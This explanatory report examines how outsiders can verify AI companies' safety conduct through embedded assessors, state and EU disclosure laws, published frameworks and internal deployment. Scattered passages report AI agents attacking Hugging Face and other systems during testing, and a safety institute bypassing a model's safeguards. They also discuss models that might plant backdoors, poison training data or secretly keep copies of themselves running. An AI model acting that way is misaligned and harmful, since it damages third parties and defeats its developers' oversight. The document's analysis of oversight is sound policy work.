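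None of the four projects at OpenAI is a general check on whether managers keep the company's safety commitments. Amodei's pledge included such a check and incident reporting, but METR's first published work under the new access was about the pace of Anthropic's research. Embedded assessors have so far told the public more about what AI models can do and how risky they are than about how managers make decisions.

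### Can assessors who need the companies' goodwill be trusted?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that whatever authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Embedded evaluators differ in this respect from the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei compared them, because a bank can't send its government supervisors away.

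METR depends on the companies in smaller ways too. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it says several AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). It uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that took offense could withdraw them, making much of METR's work slower and more expensive.

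The best reply is that assessors have already published information outsiders could not otherwise have learned, some of it unwelcome to the companies. The missing answer in Anthropic's survey is a small example. In another, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

A more important example is the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated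 from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression than its private analysis supported. Only someone who had seen both the statement and the analysis could have pointed this out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

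METR published the review on November 5 along with the results of its longer stay. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, equivalent to about two and a half people full time, and had held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of model abilities implied a figure of 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

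Embedded assessors can examine confidential evidence, but the company can limit what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent assessor might have reached a different estimate.

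Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says that if assessors publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a good investigation from a bad one, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly assessor. Publishing the evidence also lets other companies copy safety methods that work. She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, since a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The November assessment was much further from it, although METR had deeper access.

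Dependence on a company reduces the credibility of an assessor's good news more than its bad news. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem, and that a fully independent assessor would find and report such a problem 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If this assessor reports nothing serious, the reader's estimate should fall to about 5%. If fear of losing access lowers the chance of a report to 50%, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 11%, which is still useful. Bad news from a dependent assessor deserves at least as much belief as bad news from an independent one, because someone who needs the company's goodwill has little reason to invent a fault.

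So Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR's work, but is right that METR can't check Anthropic as a regulator could. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions, and Transluce's published terms don't give it the power to stop a release. The company can also decline to renew the agreement unless a law requires the audit.

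Anthropic has passed one modest test of its willingness to accept criticism from an assessor. After METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, Anthropic gave METR more access in August. But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, which made the criticism easier to accept. No embedded assessor has yet told the public that a company's models were too dangerous to keep using, so nobody knows whether a company would let an assessor stay after saying so.

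## The case for disclosure required by law

Companies have mostly answered surveys and invited assessors by choice, and they can stop, as Anthropic and Mistral did when they stopped preparing reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Anthropic could also end METR's access after a harsh assessment, but it couldn't end an investigation by a state attorney general.

Voluntary disclosure also works worst for the companies that outsiders know least about, such as the four that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. A legal duty backed by fines applies whether or not a company wants to disclose.

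A law can also make silence easier to interpret, because omitting a required result is itself a violation. California and Illinois also forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A penalty for lying strengthens the economists' argument that silence reveals bad news.

### What the laws make visible

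California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, but developers have until 2028 to meet the Illinois law's duties on frameworks and audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine them only a year later, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet the Act's duties, and companies that don't sign it have to show that they comply in some other way.

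| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework; a report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments; from 2027, a yearly state report on incidents that names no companies | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use, by default every three months; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
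| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Quarterly summaries on internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | A report with each new model; from 2028, a safety framework and a redacted report from a yearly audit; from 2029, state findings on incidents without company names | Summaries on internal use, by default every three months; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
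| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | A summary of the content used to train each model | Technical documentation; safety framework; detailed reports on models on the market; reports of serious incidents | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes developers publish risk information that the EU requires them to send to regulators. This makes California's law more useful to people who grade companies on the public record. But a company can satisfy the duty to report on each model with a system card, so the law adds little to what Anthropic or OpenAI already published and mainly prevents them from stopping publication. A large developer that released a new frontier model without a system card, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now break California law unless it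 published summaries of its risk assessments elsewhere.

The public sees much less of what happens inside the companies. California and Illinois both keep incident reports, summaries on internal use and employees' complaints out of public records. Illinois also exempts auditors' working papers.

The most important new provision is the audit required by SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California and New York ask companies to describe how they use outside assessors, whereas Illinois will make large developers hire an auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a first in the United States. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must get all the materials it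 reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on company premises.

The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators could demand it later.

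The Illinois audit is narrower than METR's work at Anthropic in one respect. The auditor checks whether the company obeys the law and follows its own framework, but the law sets no limit on how much risk that framework may allow. An auditor could truthfully report that a company complied fully even if its framework lets it release a dangerous model.

### What the laws require on internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, examines how these laws treat models that companies use internally. It finds problems with which models the laws cover, when companies must reassess them and what officials can learn. The paper appeared before Illinois passed SB 315, but most of its criticisms apply to that law too.

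SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", and Illinois copied the word without defining it. A company might reasonably apply it to a model that thousands of employees use for email, but not to one that a small team lets rewrite its training code, although the second use is riskier. RAISE also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This limit hardly matters for a product sold nationwide, but RAISE might not cover a model that a company develops and uses only in its California offices.

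The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, and systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up a company's commercial research doesn't qualify for the scientific exemption. They also argue that when a developer connects a model to tools and infrastructure so that its staff can use it, the Act usually treats the model as if it were on the market. Their reading is plausible, but they acknowledge that the key boundaries are untested.

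Timing is a problem because companies change internal models continuously, while the laws rely on fixed dates and on changes that the company considers material. Suppose a company reassesses a model only after a change that improves its performance by at least 5%. If it makes a 3% improvement every week, no single change triggers a reassessment, but after 13 weeks the model is 47% better. The quarterly summary would eventually cover the improvement, but by then staff might have relied on the stronger model for months. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when a company has reason to believe that its earlier safety argument no longer holds. This is a better test in principle, but the company still decides when it has such a reason.

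Officials may not learn much even from a prompt report. The state laws require summaries of internal risk assessments but not the data behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in SB 53 or RAISE for checking whether a summary is accurate. Officials who received only a summary could be overly reassured, as readers of the public version of Anthropic's August risk report were.

European officials have a similar problem with models that a company never sells. The Code requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. For purely internal models, officials mainly get the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. They can ask for more, but only about models they know exist. New York and Illinois require large developers to register with the state, which shows officials which companies to watch but not which models those companies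 run.

Incident reports could fill some of the gap, but Illinois defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines with the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it subverts the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's definition is almost the same. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion threshold. The attack would therefore probably count only if officials found that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way.

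Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or runs it with fewer safeguards. That would replace the vague word "extensively" with better questions, but officials would still depend on the company for the answers. A threshold based on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless models that companies use heavily and miss some dangerous ones that they use lightly.

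### How regulators are using their powers

The European Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said the requests covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, how outsiders evaluate them, and how companies monitor their use.

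OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Commission's AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. This directly supports compulsory disclosure, because a regulator had seen what the companies were willing to share and found that it needed more. But the public hasn't seen the voluntary documents or the companies' replies, so it can't judge whether the missing material was important.

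Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal investigations in December, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission wants to know more about how the companies' agents broke into other organizations' systems, and whether any of the victims were in the EU.

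The companies' best legal defense may be that these incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

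The duty to report incidents is also in dispute. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but might not require companies to report future incidents. OpenAI did notify the EU of that attack. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents without undue delay, but it isn't entirely clear how serious an incident has to be, so the missing report doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law.

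A research exemption makes sense for experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory, but it is much harder to defend once a test has broken into another company's computers. Outsiders can test only released products. If the lawyers are right about the text, the Commission's powers are also strongest over those products and weakest over unreleased models.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its much older power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic became public on September 30, as the companies faced scrutiny over security incidents they had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In October the FTC sent each company a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 it demanded testimony from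 Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies have reportedly received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

These powers let the FTC compare a company's marketing with its internal incident records and then question the people responsible. No grader or invited assessor can do that without the company's consent. But the FTC looks for harm to consumers, so it might not pursue a reckless internal experiment that harmed no customer and contradicted no public claim.

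Outsiders shouldn't treat a subpoena as evidence of bad conduct, because regulators can choose targets for political reasons. Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and the testimony demands arrived on the day it pitched them its share offering, though the timing may have been a coincidence. The subpoenaed documents would be much better evidence than the subpoena itself, but they may stay confidential unless the FTC brings a case.

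### Objections to relying on the law

If companies send their most revealing reports to officials in confidence, most outsiders learn nothing new from them. Supporters of these laws can reply that companies will be franker in private, and that an official who reads an alarming report can act on it without publishing it. But that helps only if the official acts, and the public can't tell whether a regulator found nothing wrong or didn't read the reports. The anonymized yearly reports from California and Illinois won't help the public much in telling the difference.

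Companies might also meet the law's formal requirements without becoming safer. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audit as an answer to this, because it requires companies to show that their procedures work as intended, not just document them. The audit should catch a company that never runs a test it promised, but it will do less about one that promises a weak test and runs it. The duty to comply also gives cautious lawyers a reason to make promises vaguer. People already dispute whether companies have broken their own frameworks.

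The state fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, the highest Illinois fine, $3 million, is about 80 minutes' revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million. The state laws can still be useful, because a finding that a company misled the public about catastrophic risk could cost it far more than $3 million in lost customers and lawsuits. But only the state attorney general can bring a case under SB 315, which gives private citizens no right to sue, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

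The EU's larger fines won't deter companies that doubt the Commission will impose them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resources of the Commission's enforcement. The Commission did send its first demands within weeks of gaining its powers, which is quick for a regulator, but it hasn't yet shown that it can evaluate the answers.

Cost is a weaker objection to the laws as they stand. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold, and the three states' rules are similar enough that a company can reuse much of its paperwork. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI supported SB 315 although an industry trade group opposed it. But the threshold would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model from the audit and the summaries on internal use.

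Stricter rules for internal use could burden companies more, because they might need to document thousands of experiments that turn out to be harmless. Kwon and Casper accept that badly drawn rules could discourage useful research. They also point out that nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site and drug regulators see trial plans before testing begins, so other industries already give officials access without publishing trade secrets. The EU may be moving in this direction. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of the most powerful models.

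## Whether published commitments predict what companies do

California and Illinois hold large developers to the frameworks they publish, and graders score the wording of those frameworks. Both practices work much better if outsiders can learn about a company's conduct from its promises. Since any company can promise to be careful, a promise is informative only if a careless company would lose a lot by making it.

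In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for Georgetown University's CSET research center, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the theory of *costly signals* to AI. A signal is costly if the sender would suffer politically, financially or in reputation by going back on it. A company can send one by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. It can also sink money into testing facilities before anyone asks, or accept future costs, such as continuing checks on how it uses its chips. Or it can invest in something that may recover its cost over time, such as models that are easier to interpret.

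Most promises in safety frameworks are attempts by companies to bind themselves, which works only if somebody notices a breach. Suppose that promising a difficult safety test earns a company $10 million in goodwill. A careful company spends $4 million on the test and comes out ahead. A careless one skips the test and loses $50 million if outsiders find out. If they have a 10% chance of finding out, its expected loss is only $5 million, so it makes the same promise and outsiders learn nothing from it. If they have a 50% chance, its expected loss is $25 million, and only the careful company promises. SB 53's fine of up to $1 million would make little difference here compared with the chance of discovery.

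*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. A filter that blocks questions about weapons is hard to fake, because anyone can try to get past it.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

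These scores measure published evidence, not conduct. A company got a point only if its own documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company that scored zero may have broken its promise or kept it without publishing evidence.

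The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where the average was 23% and most companies scored zero. (The paper's abstract gives 17%, apparently because the results table gives Palantir full marks while the text says it scored zero.) Some secrecy is reasonable, but at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose something without making theft easier.

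Other scores were too generous. The average for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92%, but half the companies made no such models, and many got their points for that reason. Without this commitment, the overall average would be about 47%. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got its child-protection point for working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

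The two scorers agreed on 76% of their first judgments, compared with about half if they had guessed at random. The wording of the commitments caused much of the difficulty in scoring. For example, it's hard to say what would count as failing to "empower" a safety team. The version that the first seven companies signed also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one arguably had no obligations under it.

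Wang and colleagues add that nobody can tell from the public record whether the companies did anything they wouldn't have done without the commitments. That matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to ask for more promises, but less to an outsider trying to predict conduct, because a company that promises only what it already plans to do still reveals its plans.

### The Seoul commitments

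The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, at least in part. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, in early 2025, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

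Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 that have published a framework. Six of the other eight had published nothing when METR compiled the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarized its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

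Sixty percent of the signatories kept a promise that required them only to write and publish a document. The leading American developers all did, although xAI didn't finish its framework until months after the deadline. METR counted publications and warns readers not to take inclusion in its list as approval of a document's substance.

The promise not to develop or deploy models that are too dangerous matters far more, but no comparable count exists for it. A company could also avoid breaking that promise by raising its threshold for what counts as too dangerous.

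### How the pledges to pause changed

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios quotes them as calling this "moving the goalposts". But Anthropic and OpenAI made quite different changes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. The new version presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will "strive to advance" but doesn't promise to adopt alone.

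Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. Governments had acted slowly. One company might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone, since the research organization RAND thinks stopping the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

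The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from 2024, also let it do so if any rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they criticize the company for letting people believe the pledge was firmer.

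OpenAI has kept stronger wording in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did. To reduce its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm the release rigorously, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that it wasn't meaningfully adding to the overall risk.

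OpenAI first had to apply this rule in August 2026, when it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. It paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new controls. A day after the decision, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed these controls, which included isolated test environments and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold.

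Whether this was a "halt" depends on how one reads the framework. The rule requires OpenAI to have specified safeguards, not to have finished building them, so the company may have satisfied it within a day by publishing a list. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 it still described an update as future work. An outsider who relied on that expectation would have been wrong, though OpenAI had not promised the update.

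OpenAI's conduct was also stricter than its framework in some ways. Its two-week pause in reinforcement learning extended beyond the one model near the Critical threshold, and the company reported great cost and delay. Someone who had read only the framework would have wrongly predicted a complete stop on Astra and no wider pause.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive has made a similar argument to Anthropic's, that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. This might be a sincere conclusion from experience or a convenient excuse, and outsiders have trouble telling which because both explanations predict the same events. A company usually discovers that a rule is unworkable when its models get close to the threshold, which is also when the rule becomes expensive, and it will probably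 blame its competitors whether or not it is sincere.

The timing of Anthropic's policy change is somewhat suspicious. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to argue in detail that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Shortly after surveying employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that point, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. But Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place, it explained the change openly, and it promised regular risk reports that also cover internal models if they pose significant extra risk. A company that only wanted fewer constraints would have had little reason to add those reports.

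Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a pledge the company wouldn't keep. They are right if Anthropic would never have paused. If there was some chance that it would have, dropping the pledge gave up some protection, and Williams and Freund acknowledge that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

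In its new policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. This promise could eventually help outsiders decide whether the policy predicts what the company does. OpenAI's new controls might qualify, but outsiders can't yet measure how well they work or what they would cost Anthropic.

Frequent revisions make published commitments harder to track. Anthropic issued four versions of its safety policy between February and May 2026. It published marked-up comparisons for the last three, but its list of versions shows none for version 3.0, which changed the most.

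### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk, one level below "Critical". Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards required by its own framework and had therefore violated California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

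The dispute is about one table in the framework. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale, and it sets no further condition. But the neighboring column, which describes the risk, refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

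OpenAI says the safeguards are required only when a model has both abilities. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

Other parts of the framework support both sides. In a separate table, OpenAI suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and is rated High in any category. That fits its view that autonomy is the trigger. But the extra line under cybersecurity would add little if this suggestion already covered hacking. OpenAI could reply that the line turns the suggestion into a requirement.

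The two sides agree on much of what OpenAI did. It monitored internal use of its coding models, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report. If the framework required such protection for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI didn't have it.

Even on OpenAI's reading of the rule, outsiders can't tell whether the model was autonomous enough to trigger it. The company based its judgment on indirect tests and expert opinion, and admitted it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first on benchmarks for autonomous work. The system card also reports that CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making discoveries after tens of hours on difficult hacking tasks. This shows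 that the model could keep making progress for a long time, but not that it could complete an attack unaided.

OpenAI rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule out that ability, but it left out the misalignment safeguards because the model hadn't demonstrated autonomy. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have argued that the model was too limited to act alone, which the framework lists as an acceptable claim in a safeguards report, but it would have had to present evidence first.

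Nobody outside OpenAI can establish what the company meant by the table it wrote in 2025. Drafts or messages from that time might settle the question, but the California attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. The critics' best point is that, whatever the company meant, it could have clarified the rule before releasing a model to which the rule might apply, but instead gave its interpretation on the day of the release.

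The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those models had reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI could hardly repeat its earlier defense. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, several experts argued that the models had reached the Critical level, at which development should have stopped.

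The wording here also leaves room for doubt. A model can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston thought the models had reached the threshold but conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. A model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack on a "hardened" target when given only a general goal, but people can disagree about whether Hugging Face was hardened and whether the attack was novel. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In August it said it had rated one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it gave no separate rating for the more capable one.

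Such allegations may now be harder to pursue in court because OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its legal duties in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company with two such documents could break a promise in its better-known policy without necessarily violating the framework that regulators enforce.

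### Which promises have held

GPT-5.3-Codex also shows which promises outsiders can rely on more. The same row of OpenAI's table requires safeguards against misuse by customers, and nobody disputes that OpenAI built them. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added filters and restricted some uses to verified customers. Outsiders can test such safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around them in about ten hours. OpenAI kept its promise to build the safeguards, but they didn't work as well as one might hope.

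Anthropic's record is similar. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards it had promised for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it says its policy led it to develop better filters. It had described these safeguards in detail beforehand and had the resources to implement them. It had left the safeguards for more dangerous models largely undefined, and it no longer promises to adopt those unilaterally.

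Companies have also mostly kept recent promises to publish particular documents. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and it published one that month and another in August. OpenAI's September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposed that the company require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of its process. Outsiders can confirm that a report exists, but they have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how it uses safety cases.

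Companies' promises have predicted their behavior poorly when the promised action was expensive and far in the future, and the company itself decided whether the conditions for it had been met. The pledges to pause are the clearest example. Promises about internal safeguards also have a weak record, but there are so few cases, and so much of the evidence comes from the companies, that a few contrary examples could change this assessment.

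Outsiders can't always tell whether a company still has the staff to carry out its promises. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of very capable models. An auditor could check such promises without deciding how dangerous a model is.

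Anthropic's new list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap, will provide another test. The goals aren't binding, but the company promises to grade its progress in public. It could meet its goal of launching "moonshot" security projects by starting a small one. Another goal is to develop a method that finds weaknesses better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program do. Success at that would be harder to fake, especially if Anthropic published what the method and the participants had each found.

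## Whether internal use of AI models can be known from outside

When a company releases a model, thousands of people try it within hours, testers run benchmarks on it, and the company usually publishes a system card. None of this has to happen if the company gives the model only to its own staff. No outside users can notice odd behavior, there is no launch date to report, and the company often publishes nothing. Outsiders may also have no single model to ask about. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic says it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

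Companies may therefore use their strongest models internally for months before outsiders learn of them, partly, perhaps, to build the next models. Stix and colleagues explain that companies have a strong incentive to do this because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that can automate that work first will improve its next models faster than its rivals, and it then has less reason to sell its best model. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that some models might only ever be used internally.

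Their main fear is that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could help build later models. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined whether the model might hide backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, poison the training data of future models, or keep copies of itself running inside the company without permission.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

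Stix and colleagues reserve the term for models that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues also include public models that do *privileged tasks* inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, evaluating other models and doing safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was on sale to the public, but Anthropic also described it in a sabotage risk report as the model its staff used most, including for coding and data generation. A rule based on the narrower definition would not require Anthropic to report on any of this work, whereas one based on the broader definition would require it to report what the model did, how closely people supervised it and what safeguards applied.

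The narrower definition also handles limited releases poorly. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Once they had access, the model would have stopped counting as internally deployed because it was no longer exclusive to Anthropic, even though almost nobody outside the company could test it.

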